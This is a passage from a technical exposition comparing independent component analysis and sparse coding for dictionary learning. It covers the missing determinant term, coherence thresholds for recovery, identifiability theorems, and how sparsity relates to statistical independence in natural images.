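Since W = A⁻¹, a small change in A changes W by −W(ΔA)W. Substituting the rule for ΔA gives ΔW ∝ (I − φ(s)sᵀ)W, the natural-gradient ICA rule. They also report that Olshausen and Field's approximation tends to break down at low noise. One difficulty is that the residual, which drives learning, shrinks in proportion to σ². The original algorithm is therefore hard to use at low noise, where its objective is closest to ICA's.

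The missing determinant also limits the original argument that sparseness leads to independence. Olshausen and Field reasoned that if a code preserves the joint entropy of the coefficients, lowering their individual entropies must make them less dependent. But for a square, noise-free dictionary A, the joint entropy is H(x) − log|det A|, and accurate reconstruction keeps A invertible without fixing its determinant. The individual entropies can therefore fall because the joint entropy has fallen, without the coefficients becoming more independent.

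### When the dictionary is orthonormal

If the dictionary elements have unit length and are at right angles to each other, A is orthonormal and |det A| = 1. Its inverse is its transpose, so each coefficient is aᵢ·x. ICA with a Laplacian prior then finds the orthonormal A that minimises the average of Σ|aᵢ·x|, and noise-free sparse coding over orthonormal dictionaries solves the same problem. The two objectives agree on every finite data set, so they have the same local and global optima.

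This restriction is reasonable for whitened data that follow the noise-free ICA model, because whitening puts the true elements at right angles. Unlike standard ICA algorithms, sparse coding algorithms usually leave the angles free, but the determinant matters less when the true elements are at right angles. For example, in two dimensions with Laplacian coefficients, an orthonormal true dictionary is still a local minimum of the sparse coding objective when the search includes other pairs of unit-length elements.

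Olshausen and Field flattened the spectrum of their photographs before training, because squared error would otherwise give most weight to low spatial frequencies. They also filtered out the highest frequencies. This preprocessing brings the problem closer to the orthonormal case, which may be one reason Bell and Sejnowski obtained such similar dictionary elements from images prepared the same way.

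An orthonormal dictionary also preserves much of the equivalence when there is noise. The reconstruction error then separates into one term per coefficient, and the best coefficient is u = aᵢ·x moved towards zero by θσ², or exactly zero if |u| is smaller than that. Substituting this value back into the MAP objective leaves the penalty

- u²/(2σ²) if |u| ≤ θσ²
- θ|u| − θ²σ²/2 otherwise.

Sparse coding with noise therefore learns the same orthonormal dictionary as noise-free ICA with a different prior, whose negative logarithm is this rounded version of the absolute value. The logistic prior of infomax gives a penalty with nearly the same shape. With θ = 1 and σ² = 2, both penalties grow like u²/4 near zero and have slope 1 far from it. The codes still differ, because sparse coding sets small coefficients to zero and ICA returns u itself.

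This separation is not possible when elements overlap, and noise in practice is not always negligible. Olshausen and Field's codes left a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Lewicki and Olshausen assumed a noise variance about 30 times smaller than the one they attribute to that work. They also learned a complete dictionary for 8 × 8 patches and compared it with one from standard ICA. Both learning rules account for the determinant, so they differed only in the assumed noise and the prior. Under Lewicki and Olshausen's model, the two dictionaries needed an estimated 4.69 and 4.80 bits per pixel, while a Fourier dictionary needed 5.48. The noise level and prior made little difference on this measure, but the gap was 0.6 bits on a second estimate, based on the entropy of the coefficients.

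### Two elements 60 degrees apart

To see the effect of the missing determinant, suppose the true dictionary has two overlapping unit-length elements 60° apart, so their coherence is 0.5. The sources are independent, and each has the Laplacian density ½exp(−|s|), with an average absolute value of 1. There is no noise and the data are unlimited.

Consider every pair of unit-length elements that is symmetric about the same central line as the true pair, with an angle ω between them. If c = cos 30°/cos(ω/2) and d = sin 30°/sin(ω/2), the first coefficient this pair assigns to the data is

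u₁ = ((c + d)/2)s₁ + ((c − d)/2)s₂,

and u₂ is the same with the sources exchanged. For positive a and b, two such Laplacian sources satisfy E|as₁ + bs₂| = (a² + ab + b²)/(a + b). The signs of a and b do not matter, because the sources are symmetric.

At ω = 72°, for example, u₁ = 0.961s₁ + 0.110s₂. Its average absolute value is 0.972, and the sparse coding penalty for the two coefficients together is 1.944. This pair mixes the sources, yet its penalty is lower than the penalty of 2 for the pair that generated the data.

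In ICA, the lengths of the elements can vary. The maximum average log-likelihood over these lengths is −log sin ω − 2 log(C/2) − 2 − 2 log 2, where C is the sparse coding loss of the unit-length pair and sin ω is the pair's determinant.

| Angle between elements | Sparse coding cost, unit lengths | ICA log-likelihood, free lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 50° | 2.161 | −3.274 |
| 55° | 2.064 | −3.250 |
| 60° (true) | 2.000 | −3.242 |
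| 66° | 1.957 | −3.252 |
| 72° | 1.944 | −3.279 |
| 80° | 1.963 | −3.334 |
| 90° | 2.041 | −3.427 |

The likelihood is highest at the true angle, 60°, but the sparse coding cost falls until about 72.1° and then rises. More data would not remove this difference, since both are averages over the whole distribution.

We can see where the reduction comes from by moving only a₂, replacing it with a unit vector in the direction of a₂ − 0.1a₁, which is slightly further from a₁. The second coefficient becomes 0.954s₂, because a₂ − 0.1a₁ has length 0.954, and the first becomes s₁ + 0.1s₂. Adding 0.1s₂ raises the first coefficient's average absolute value by only 0.009, because s₂ has the opposite sign to s₁ as often as it has the same sign. The second coefficient's average absolute value falls by 0.046.

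If the shift is a small b instead of 0.1, it lowers the objective by about b times the cosine between the elements and raises it by only about b². A small enough shift therefore always lowers the objective unless the cosine is zero. In the likelihood, the shift of 0.1 raises log|det A| by 0.047, which more than cancels the reduction.

The size of the error depends on the overlap. For a true coherence of 0.1, which is an angle of 84.3°, the symmetric pair that minimizes the objective has an angle of 86.6°. For the pair in the running example, with coherence 0.6, the true angle is 53.1° and the learned angle is 67.8°. In all these cases the learned cosine is about 0.6 times the true one, so sparse coding of Laplacian sources makes a dictionary look less coherent than it is.

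The same conclusion follows from the conditions for a stationary point. With a Laplacian prior, ICA can stop only if E[sign(uᵢ)uⱼ] = 0 for every pair of different coefficients. Sparse coding with unit-length elements can stop only if

E[sign(uᵢ)uⱼ] = (aᵢ·aⱼ)E|uⱼ|.

Independent, symmetric sources make the left side zero, so the true dictionary satisfies the second condition only if its elements are at right angles. Olshausen and Field control the lengths by rescaling the elements after each update, which does not change their directions and so leads to the same 72° in this symmetric example. One could instead minimise the objective over filters whose outputs must have unit variance. The true filters would then be a local optimum whatever the angle between the dictionary elements, but both filters could pick out the same source.

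Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images with known elements. One test used single pixels with Laplacian activity, and another used gratings. In both, the elements are at right angles to each other, so the missing determinant should have little effect. A third test used overlapping Gabor functions, which are localised wave patterns, and they reported that the algorithm recovered these too. However, they judged recovery from pictures of the elements, where a shift of a few degrees could easily go unnoticed.

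### Coefficients that are exactly zero

A Laplacian coefficient is often small but has no chance of being exactly zero. Suppose instead that each source, independently of the other, is nonzero with probability p and exactly zero otherwise, and that its nonzero values have a symmetric distribution such as the Laplacian.

Shifting a₂ away from a₁ by a small amount b still reduces the second coefficient by about b times the cosine. But the effect on the first coefficient is different. Whenever s₁ is zero, the first coefficient was zero and is now bs₂, so the penalty rises by b|s₂|, and no opposite sign can offset it. Per unit of E|s₂|, the shift adds (1 − p)b to the cost and saves b times the cosine. The true pair is therefore a local minimum if

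coherence < 1 − p.

On the symmetric path of the 60° example, both elements move, so the same comparison applies to each. The true angle is a local minimum of the sparse coding objective if each source is zero more than half the time. With zeros 60% of the time, the objective, in units of a source's average size, is 2.125 at 55°, 2 at 60° and 2.022 at 66°, with a sharp corner at 60°. With zeros 20% of the time, the corner is too shallow to create a minimum there, and the lowest value on the path is 1.978, at about 68°. The ICA likelihood has its local maximum at 60° in both cases, because the determinant cancels the decrease in the objective and leaves only the increase from the zeros.

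This is still useful if the inactive values are tiny rather than exactly zero, because the corner becomes a narrow rounded valley and the optimum moves only slightly. A Laplacian source has no such separation between inactive and active values, and its optimum can be far away.

Gribonval and Schnass chose a model with exact zeros for the same reason. They observe that with Laplacian coefficients, the minimum of the cost cannot lie exactly at the true dictionary, however many samples there are. They note that a Laplacian prior still looks natural, because minimising absolute values corresponds to maximising a likelihood. In their Bernoulli–Gaussian model, each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn from a standard Gaussian.

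Their general result concerns a fixed set of data points and does not assume a distribution. For two elements, the true dictionary is a strict local minimum if

|Σ sign(s₁)s₂ − (a₁·a₂)Σ|s₂|| < Σ |s₂| over the points where s₁ = 0,

and the same holds with the sources exchanged. The left side measures how far the data are from the stationarity condition of the previous example, and the right side is the margin that the zeros provide. Dividing by the number of points and letting it grow gives coherence < 1 − p for independent sources.

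Gribonval and Schnass found the same threshold by simulation in two dimensions. They varied p and the coherence, drew the coefficients 100 times for each combination, and checked whether the minima of the cost were at the true dictionary or its reordered copy. Errors were very rare when the coherence was below 1 − p, at least for small p. On one set of 1,000 points with p = 0.7 and coherence 0.05, these were the only minima, even though about half the points used both dictionary elements.

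### More than two dimensions

With n elements, Gribonval and Schnass replace the coherence by a stricter quantity. For each element they take its dot products with all the others, square them, add them up and take the square root. If N is the number of data points, their theorem requires the largest of these values to be below

1 − p − √(πn/(2N)).

The true dictionary is then a local minimum, except with a probability that falls quickly once N is larger than a constant times n log n. This growth rate is nearly as slow as possible, but the constant is large. For 100 orthonormal elements with half the coefficients zero, their bound on the failure probability drops below 1 only with well over a million data points. The actual probability may be much lower than the bound. In one of their three-dimensional examples, again with an orthonormal dictionary and p = 0.5, 20 points were enough, but in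 another, with p = 0.9, 100 were too few.

The limit on overlap is also stricter than necessary. With 100 elements in 100 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 between every pair, and five active coefficients on average (p = 0.05), the combined overlap is 0.1 × √99 = 0.995. This exceeds the limit of 0.95, so the theorem does not apply. Gribonval and Schnass's underlying condition on the data is much weaker. With unlimited data, it holds in this example for cosines up to about 0.4. They suspected that the largest single cosine might be a better measure than the combined overlap. *Local identifiability of l1-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) later gave a sufficient and almost necessary condition for complete dictionaries, and *On the Local Correctness of L1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the local analysis to overcomplete ones.

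A local minimum is a limited guarantee, because an algorithm reaches it only from a good starting point. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) gives an example in which the true dictionary is a local minimum but another dictionary has a lower cost. The true dictionary is therefore not the only minimum in general, although Gribonval and Schnass had hoped it would be, as it was in their two-dimensional plots. The 2019 paper instead examines when the true dictionary is the only sharp minimum, meaning one where the cost has a corner, as it does at 60° in the example above.

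Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients are independent and, for every p below 1, non-Gaussian. ICA can therefore identify a complete dictionary however much its elements overlap, as long as they are linearly independent. The bound of 1 − p on coherence comes from the sparse coding objective, not from a lack of information in the data.

Restoring the determinant term therefore corrects the objective. If the average absolute value of each coefficient is fixed at 1, the penalty Σ|wᵢ·x| is constant on average, and maximising the Laplacian ICA likelihood is equivalent to minimising |det A|, the volume that the elements span. *BLISS* (2026), a paper on identifying linear systems with sparse inputs, draws on a recent proof that a constrained volume-minimisation problem identifies complete sparse dictionaries up to order and scale. The proof uses geometric conditions on the sparse coefficients instead of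 classical ICA's assumption that they are independent.

### Conditions for agreement

| Condition | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| As many linearly independent elements as dimensions | A has no inverse, so the likelihood no longer reduces to a prior term and a determinant |
| Negligible noise | The MAP coefficients differ from A⁻¹x. With an orthonormal A, the same dictionary still solves an ICA problem with a different prior |
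| A sparse coding penalty equal to the negative log of the ICA prior | The two methods score the same coefficients differently and may choose different dictionaries on finite data |
| Super-Gaussian sources | Both methods can choose mixtures of the sources |
| Fixed or controlled element lengths, for sparse coding only | The dictionary grows without limit |
| A constant determinant, as for an orthonormal A on whitened data | Sparse coding spreads overlapping elements apart, from 60° to about 72° for Laplacian sources |
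| If the elements overlap, enough exact zeros (coherence below 1 − p in two dimensions) | The true dictionary is not a local minimum of the absolute-value cost, although ICA can still recover it |

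## Do sparsity and independence pick out the same features?

ICA and sparse coding agree most closely when the data come from independent, super-Gaussian sources. Natural images and language model activations may have no such sources. An ICA algorithm returns n filters either way, so we can't tell from the filters alone whether independent sources exist. For real data, we need to know how sparsity relates to independence and how independent the learned coefficients are.

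### When lower entropy means less dependence

The identity that links the joint and separate entropies of infomax's squashed outputs also holds for the filter outputs u = Wx:

H(u) = H(u₁) + … + H(uₙ) − I(u₁, …, uₙ)

The mutual information I measures the dependence among the outputs. If the joint entropy H(u) is constant, lowering the sum of the marginal entropies by one bit also lowers I by one bit.

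David Field argued for sparse codes along these lines, and Bell and Sejnowski state that the argument assumes constant joint entropy. For linear filters, this requires |det W| to be constant. It is constant if we compare only orthonormal filters, or only filters whose outputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. In the second case, |det W| = 1/√(det C), where C is the covariance matrix of x.

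Bénichou and Saito's *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations* therefore considers only transformations with determinant 1 or −1 and looks for the one with the smallest sum of marginal entropies.

### Low entropy without sparsity

Low entropy and sparsity are related but different properties. At a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution. A distribution with a sharper peak or a flatter top than the Gaussian has lower entropy, but only the sharper peak makes a variable sparse.

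| Distribution at unit variance | Average absolute value | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 0.707 | 1.943 |
| Gaussian | 0.798 | 2.047 |
| Triangular | 0.816 | 2.014 |
| Uniform | 0.866 | 1.792 |

Sparse coding penalises the average absolute value, which is smallest for the Laplacian, but the uniform distribution has the lowest entropy. Bénichou and Saito separate the two criteria with an example of two independent uniform variables. Infomax with a sparse prior returns these variables rotated by 45 degrees because the rotated coefficients are sparser. The rotation raises the sum of the marginal entropies from 3.585 to 4.028 bits but leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so the rotated coefficients have 0.443 bits of mutual information.

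The opposite conflict occurs with Hyvärinen and Oja's sparse but dependent pair, whose four equally likely values are (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). On the original axes, each coefficient has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the coefficients share 1 bit of information. After a 45-degree rotation, each coefficient is either 0.71 or −0.71 and all four sign combinations are equally likely, so the coefficients are independent but never zero.

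In both examples, ICA with a Laplacian prior and orthonormal filters chooses the sparser axes over the independent ones.

### Edge filters from infomax

Bell and Sejnowski tested infomax on four photographs of natural scenes with trees and leaves. They cut out 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels, whitened them, and trained 144 filters with the logistic squashing function in 30 passes through the data. They expected the matrix learned on whitened data to be close to a rotation. The joint entropy should then have been nearly constant, as Field's argument requires.

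Most of the filters responded to edges at a particular place and orientation. The earlier conference version, Bell and Sejnowski's *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, counts 106 oriented filters, 37 small checkerboard patterns and one filter for overall brightness. Training from random starting weights, or on unwhitened data, gave similar results.

They compared the ICA filters with two other sets whose outputs are uncorrelated. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses perpendicular filters ordered by the variance of their outputs, which on images are waves that cover the whole patch. Zero-phase whitening uses a symmetric matrix, and each of its filters compares one pixel with its surroundings. The mean kurtosis of the outputs was 10.04 for ICA, 4.5 for zero-phase whitening and 3.74 for PCA.

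ICA's outputs were much sparser than PCA's, but even PCA's had a higher kurtosis than a Laplacian variable, which has 3. Sparse outputs are easy to obtain from natural images, and sparsity alone does not show that the filters are edge filters. Bell and Sejnowski also plotted the joint distribution of pairs of outputs, averaged over all pairs. ICA's averaged joint distribution was the closest to the product of the separate distributions, though this average can hide dependence in particular pairs and among larger groups.

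The dictionary elements from these photographs were oriented but not localised. When Bell and Sejnowski reran infomax on Olshausen's preprocessed images, the elements became localised wave patterns at several scales, like those from sparse coding. Part of the original difference therefore came from the preprocessing.

They list four remaining differences between the methods:

- Sparse coding can learn an overcomplete dictionary.
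- Sparse coding can ignore directions in which the data vary little.
- The sparse coding dictionary generally has no inverse from which to calculate filters.
- Infomax tries to make the coefficients independent, and sparse coding does not.

Bell and Sejnowski add that neither method guarantees independent coefficients. An exact ICA solution may not exist for a given data set, and even if one exists, an algorithm may not find it.

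### How much dependence the edge filters remove

Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, measured how much dependence different linear transformations remove from image patches of 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels. They included ICA, PCA, zero-phase whitening and a random whitening basis, which whitens the data and then rotates them at random. Although the filters look very different, the amount of dependence they removed differed by 5% or less. The extra gain from ICA was always below 2%.

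In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) extended these measurements to colour images. They gave every transformation the same determinant, so that differences in dependence equalled differences in marginal entropy. This meant they didn't have to estimate the joint entropy, which is much harder. They also tuned their ICA algorithm to the entropy estimator used in the comparison, so that ICA would perform as well as possible.

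On grey 7 × 7 patches, random whitening removed 3.13 bits of dependence per coefficient. Compared with random whitening, PCA removed 0.035 bits more and ICA removed 0.077 bits more. ICA's advantage over random whitening was only 2.4% of the total it removed, and 3.2% for colour images. The results were similar for larger patches.

Earlier studies reported much larger advantages. Lewicki and Olshausen found an improvement of 15–20% over traditional bases, but Eichhorn and colleagues note that the images in that study had already been band-pass filtered. Filtering removes many of the ordinary correlations, so the remaining gain looks larger in proportion. Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski reported an advantage of more than 100% for colour images. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same images, found less than 5%, and could not find the cause of the discrepancy.

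These percentages show that edge filters remove little dependence beyond what whitening removes. They are small partly because neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated, and any whitening transformation removes those correlations. Natural images may still contain a lot of other structure. Chandler and Field estimated that they contain more higher-order dependence than ordinary correlation, although Eichhorn and colleagues consider such estimates unreliable in high dimensions.

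A second comparison gives stronger evidence against independent sources. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on the length of its vector. Every rotation of the filters fits this model equally well, so their shape doesn't matter. The model has two parameters, whereas choosing ICA's rotation for grey patches requires 1,128. Yet on new grey patches it saved 0.287 bits per coefficient compared with random whitening, while the ICA model saved 0.088. For colour patches the savings were 0.276 and 0.164 bits.

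They also tested directly whether the ICA coefficients are independent. They shuffled the values of each coefficient separately across patches, which preserves every histogram but destroys any dependence between coefficients, and then converted the shuffled coefficients to a random whitening basis. If the coefficients had been independent, shuffling would not have changed the distribution of the outputs. But the shuffled outputs were nearly Gaussian, as expected of sums of many independent variables, while the outputs from real patches were roughly Laplacian. The ICA coefficients of natural images are therefore clearly dependent.

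### Why similar filters are weak evidence for independent sources

The agreement between infomax and sparse coding on images is consistent with this result. Their objectives are similar on whitened data, so they tend to learn similar filters from the same images, whether or not the images have independent sources.

We can construct dependent sources that give exactly the same dictionary as independent ones. Let r₁, …, rₙ be independent Laplacian variables, and let v be a contrast factor that equals 0.5 for half the patches and 1.5 for the other half. The coefficients sᵢ = vrᵢ are uncorrelated, but a large value of one makes large values of the others more likely. The correlation between the absolute values of any two coefficients is 1/6.

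For any filter w, the average absolute output is

E|w·x| = E[v] E|w·Ar|.

Since E[v] = 1, the contrast factor does not change any filter's average penalty. So with unlimited data and no noise, Laplacian ICA and sparse coding with an absolute-value penalty each learn the same dictionary as they would without the factor. Differences in contrast between image patches may explain some of the dependence that Eichhorn and colleagues found, but we can't tell from the learned filters whether this is so.

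### Equally sparse, differently dependent

Dependence can also affect which coefficients are active together. Suppose two coefficients are each nonzero for 10% of data points, with independent Gaussian values when active. We can vary how often they are active together without changing the distribution of either one, so their sparsity and marginal entropies stay the same.

| Both active | Dependence in bits | Points where a mixture of the two is nonzero | Sparse coding needs coherence below |
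|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.016 | 20% | 1 |
| 1% of points (independent) | 0 | 19% | 0.9 |
| 5% of points | 0.090 | 15% | 0.5 |
| 10% of points (always together) | 0.469 | 10% | 0 |

The last column comes from Gribonval and Schnass's condition for two elements. With independent signs and sizes, it reduces to

coherence < the probability that one coefficient is zero when the other is active.

This is the condition for the true dictionary to be a local minimum of the sparse coding objective. Sparse coding recovers two features that are never active together more easily than two independent features, even though the first pair is dependent. Features that often occur together are harder to recover, because fewer data points contain one without the other.

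Bénichou and Saito study the spike process, an extreme case of features that exclude each other. Each data point has a single 1 at a random position and zeros elsewhere. The original axes are the sparsest basis, but their coefficients are dependent. With more than two dimensions, no invertible linear transformation makes them independent.

With five or more dimensions, the original axes have the least dependence of any orthonormal basis, but they tie with a basis that is not sparse at all. In five dimensions, this other basis turns (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (0.6, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4). Each new coefficient takes one value with probability 1/5 and another with probability 4/5, just as the original coefficients do. The entropy of a discrete variable depends only on these probabilities, not on the values, so both bases have 1.29 bits of dependence, and minimising dependence gives no reason to choose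 the sparse one.

This tie depends on every spike having the same height. In *The Generalized Spike Process, Sparsity, and Statistical Independence*, Saito gave the spikes Gaussian heights and used kurtosis in place of entropy, which was too difficult to evaluate. Among orthonormal bases, the original axes then give both the sparsest coefficients and the highest total kurtosis. Among all transformations with determinant 1 or −1, they still give the sparsest coefficients, but total kurtosis has no maximum. It is not adjusted for variance, so stretching one coefficient and shrinking another by the same factor can raise it without limit.

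### Finding a dictionary without independence

The coefficients of the spike process are not independent, but its dictionary is easy to find because each data point is one of the dictionary elements. Several theorems extend this idea to data points with more than one active element. They rely on the elements occurring in varied combinations, and independence is only one way to produce that variety.

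Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied complete dictionaries without noise. They considered the values of one coefficient across all N data points. If each coefficient is nonzero with probability p, about pN of these values are nonzero. A mixture of two coefficients is nonzero wherever either one is, apart from rare cancellations, so it has more nonzero values if the two are often active at different times. In the table above, mixing two independent coefficients raises the share of nonzero values from 10% to 19%, but mixing two that are always active together leaves it at 10%.

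They prove that, with high probability, every true coefficient has at most (10/9)pN nonzero entries, while every mixture has more than (11/9)pN. The true coefficients are therefore the sparsest outputs that any filters can produce. This holds when N exceeds a constant times n log n and p is at least 1/n and below a small constant. When p is close to 1/n, roughly n log n points are needed just for every element to appear at least once.

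Spielman and colleagues draw the coefficients independently, so classical ICA theory also covers their model when data are unlimited. But in their argument, they use independence to ensure that the coefficients are active at sufficiently different times and that their values rarely cancel.

They also turned the proof into an algorithm that looks for one filter w at a time by minimising the sum of |w·x| over the data, subject to w·r = 1, where r is a data point or the sum of two. The constraint rules out w = 0, as the determinant does in ICA. Repeating this with different choices of r yields all the coefficients, with high probability, if the number active per data point is at most of order √n and N is at least of order n² log² n. The uniqueness result allows many more active coefficients than the algorithm does, so a dictionary can be unique without being easy to compute.

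In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) removed the restriction to complete dictionaries. They assume that each data point has at most k active coefficients and that no two such codes produce the same data point. They then construct a set of codes and prove that if a dictionary of the same size can also represent every resulting data point with at most k active coefficients, it must match the original up to order and scale.

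For m = 10 and k = 2, there are 45 pairs of elements, and the construction uses 90 data points for each pair. All the points for one pair lie in the plane that its two elements span. Another dictionary of ten elements also has only 45 pairs, so it must use the same pair for at least two of those 90 points. Two points in general position determine a plane, so the new pair spans the same plane as the old one. Once all the planes match, their intersections give the elements. For example, the plane of a₁ and a₂ meets the plane of a₁ and a₃ in the line along a₁.

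This argument does not assume independent coefficients. In the construction, exactly k are active every time, which makes them dependent. But the argument requires examples of every combination of k elements. With random values, k + 1 examples per combination are enough, or 135 points in the small case. For 1,000 elements with 10 active at a time, the total is about 3 × 10²⁴ points. That number is sufficient rather than necessary, but it makes the theorem hard to apply to large dictionaries. A more basic doubt is whether SAEs learn dictionaries for which the sparse codes are identifiable at all, which *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as poorly understood.

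For complete dictionaries, the requirement is much milder. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) proves that the dictionary is unique given on the order of n³/(n − k)² data points, if the points are well spread among the subspaces spanned by each set of n − 1 dictionary elements.

*Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead places the sparsity in the dictionary. It considers models with many observed variables and few coefficients, where each observed variable depends on only some of the coefficients. Many rows of A then have a single nonzero entry. These rows identify A up to order and scale, even when the coefficients are correlated, if every coefficient has enough such rows compared with the number that cluster around any other direction.

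The usual smooth criteria for finding such a matrix are flat at zero, and Cui and colleagues show that they can give biased estimates however much data there is. Their criterion has a corner at zero, which makes the true matrix a strict local optimum. With a good starting point and enough data, the estimates are as precise as if the coefficients had been observed. This result does not transfer directly to ordinary sparse coding, where the coefficients are sparse but a dictionary element can involve many observed variables.

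### What ICA needs instead

Classical ICA requires sources to be independent but doesn't need any of them to be zero, so it applies even to uniformly distributed sources, which aren't sparse. The theorems based on sparsity allow dependent sources, as long as the set of sources that are zero varies enough across samples.

ICA with a Laplacian prior can also succeed without independence. *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization* (Hu and Huang, 2023) gives the volume-minimisation proof for complete dictionaries, and *BLISS* restates its geometric condition in a form that is easier to check. When every coefficient is scaled to have an average absolute value of 1, any mixture c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ whose squared weights add up to 1 must have an average absolute value of at least 1, and it may equal 1 only if a single weight is nonzero.

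To see why this works, suppose another set of filters produces outputs u = Vs, each also with an average absolute value of 1. By the condition, no row of V can be longer than 1. The absolute determinant of V is at most the product of its row lengths, so it is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if every row picks out a single coefficient. The true filters therefore have the largest determinant, which makes them the maximum-likelihood solution under a Laplacian prior. *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) extends this approach to overcomplete dictionaries with a stronger condition on the coefficients.

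Two independent Laplacian coefficients satisfy the condition. For positive weights a and b with a² + b² = 1, the average absolute value of their mixture is (1 + ab)/(a + b), which is at least 1 because (1 − a)(1 − b) cannot be negative. Multiplying both coefficients by a shared contrast factor does not affect whether they satisfy the condition, since it already adjusts for the average size of each coefficient. Two independent uniform coefficients do not satisfy it, because the average absolute value of an equal mixture is 0.94.

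For the Gaussian-valued features in the table, let q be the probability that one is active when the other is. The average for a mixture is then q + (1 − q)(a + b), which exceeds 1 whenever both weights are nonzero and q is below 1. With unlimited data, Laplacian ICA can therefore identify these features even when q is 0.99. At q = 1, the active points form a Gaussian cloud, and no method can recover the two directions.

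## What happens to the likelihood when features outnumber dimensions?

The ICA likelihood requires the dictionary's determinant and inverse, and an overcomplete dictionary has neither. The marginal likelihood still exists, but for each data point it is an integral over infinitely many possible codes. Methods for learning the dictionary differ mainly in how they approximate this integral.

### Infinitely many codes for one data point

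Take three unit-length elements in two dimensions, at 0°, 60° and 120°: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.5, 0.866) and a₃ = (−0.5, 0.866). Since a₁ − a₂ + a₃ = 0, we can add any number t to the first and third coefficients and subtract it from the second without changing x. The exact codes for x = (1, 0) are therefore

s = (1, 0, 0) + t(1, −1, 1).

When t = 0, the code uses only a₁, and when t = −1, it is (0, 1, −1), which does not use a₁.

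In the complete case, only one code fits x, so the noise-free likelihood is the prior density at that code times |det W|. Here we have to add up the prior density along a whole line of codes. If t is the third coefficient, the other two follow from x by inverting the matrix with columns a₁ and a₂, whose determinant is 0.866. This gives

p(x | A) = (1/0.866) ∫ p₁(1 + t) p₂(−t) p₃(t) dt.

If every coefficient has the Laplacian density ½exp(−|s|), the integrand is ⅛exp(−|1 + t| − 2|t|) and the likelihood is 0.058. In general, the codes that reproduce the input exactly fill a flat space with m − n dimensions, so for 8 × 8 image patches and twice as many elements as pixels, the integral runs over 64 dimensions. The ICA derivation stops here because the logarithm of this integral does not split into a determinant term and one term per filter output.

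### Nonlinear codes and explaining away

The penalty |1 + t| + 2|t| is smallest at t = 0, so the MAP code for (1, 0) is (1, 0, 0). Under a Gaussian prior, the MAP code would instead minimise the sum of squares, giving (0.67, 0.33, −0.33). This code is a fixed linear function of x, but it spreads the input over all three elements. Lewicki and Sejnowski compared the two priors on a 64-sample segment of speech, using 128 Fourier elements. The code had far more coefficients of appreciable size under the Gaussian prior than under the Laplacian prior.

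Under the Laplacian prior, the MAP code uses the two elements, or their negatives, on either side of x. This divides the plane into six sectors, each with its own 2 × 2 inverse, so the code is linear within each sector but not over the whole plane. For x = (x₁, x₂) within 60° of a₁, the first coefficient is x₁ − |x₂|/√3. Between 60° and 120° from a₁, it is zero, because a₂ and a₃ reproduce x with a smaller penalty.

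The three coefficients are independent before we see x. Once we know that x = (1, 0), they equal 1 + t, −t and t, so any one of them determines the other two. If a₂ = 0.5, for example, a₂ and a₃ together contribute half of x, so a₁ must contribute the other half. This effect is called explaining away, where evidence for one possible cause of an observation is evidence against the others.

Explaining away is consistent with the factorial prior, because the prior describes how the coefficients vary across all data points, while explaining away concerns their distribution given one x. It also occurs in a complete model if the elements overlap and there is noise. Removing the noise eliminates it in a complete model, because x then determines every coefficient, but not in an overcomplete one.

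### What is lost when the peak replaces the integral

The posterior is the distribution of the coefficients given x. In the example, t is positive with probability 0.31, between −1 and 0 with probability 0.58, and below −1 with probability 0.11. The mean of t is −0.29, so the posterior mean of the code is about (0.71, 0.29, −0.29). The MAP code is (1, 0, 0). Each coefficient has a posterior standard deviation of 0.59, so the two zeros in the MAP code don't mean that a₂ and a₃ are probably inactive.

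The gap between the posterior mean and the MAP code depends on the input and the prior. For x = (10, 0), the posterior mean is about (9.33, 0.67, −0.67), which is much closer to the MAP code in relative terms. A sparser prior also narrows the gap. In one such prior, each coefficient is exactly zero 90% of the time and otherwise has a standard Gaussian distribution. With this prior, a noise variance of 0.01 and x = (1, 0), the posterior probability that only a₁ is active is 97%, and the posterior mean is (0.98, 0.01, −0.01).

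The peak is also a poor guide to how many elements a dictionary should have. The table compares a dictionary containing only a₁ and a₂ with the full three-element dictionary, under the Laplacian prior and without noise.

| Data point | Smallest penalty, two elements | Smallest penalty, three elements | Likelihood, two elements | Likelihood, three elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.106 | 0.058 |
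| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.106 | 0.058 |
| a₃ | 2 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.058 |

Adding an element can never raise the smallest penalty, because the code can leave the new element unused, so by this measure a larger dictionary is always at least as good. The likelihood, however, is a probability density over x and integrates to one, so if it rises near a₃ it must fall elsewhere. A third element improves the average likelihood only if enough of the data lie where the density has risen.

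### The exact gradient

To learn A by maximum likelihood, we need the derivative of log p(x | A). Lewicki and Olshausen obtain it by differentiating inside the integral. The noise is Gaussian, so differentiating p(x | A, s) with respect to A multiplies it by (x − As)sᵀ/σ². Dividing by p(x | A) then turns p(x | A, s)p(s) into the posterior, by Bayes' rule. The result is

∂ log p(x | A)/∂A = (1/σ²) E[(x − As)sᵀ | x],

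where the expectation runs over all codes, weighted by their posterior probability. If s̄ is the posterior mean and C the posterior covariance, the expectation equals

(x − As̄)s̄ᵀ − AC.

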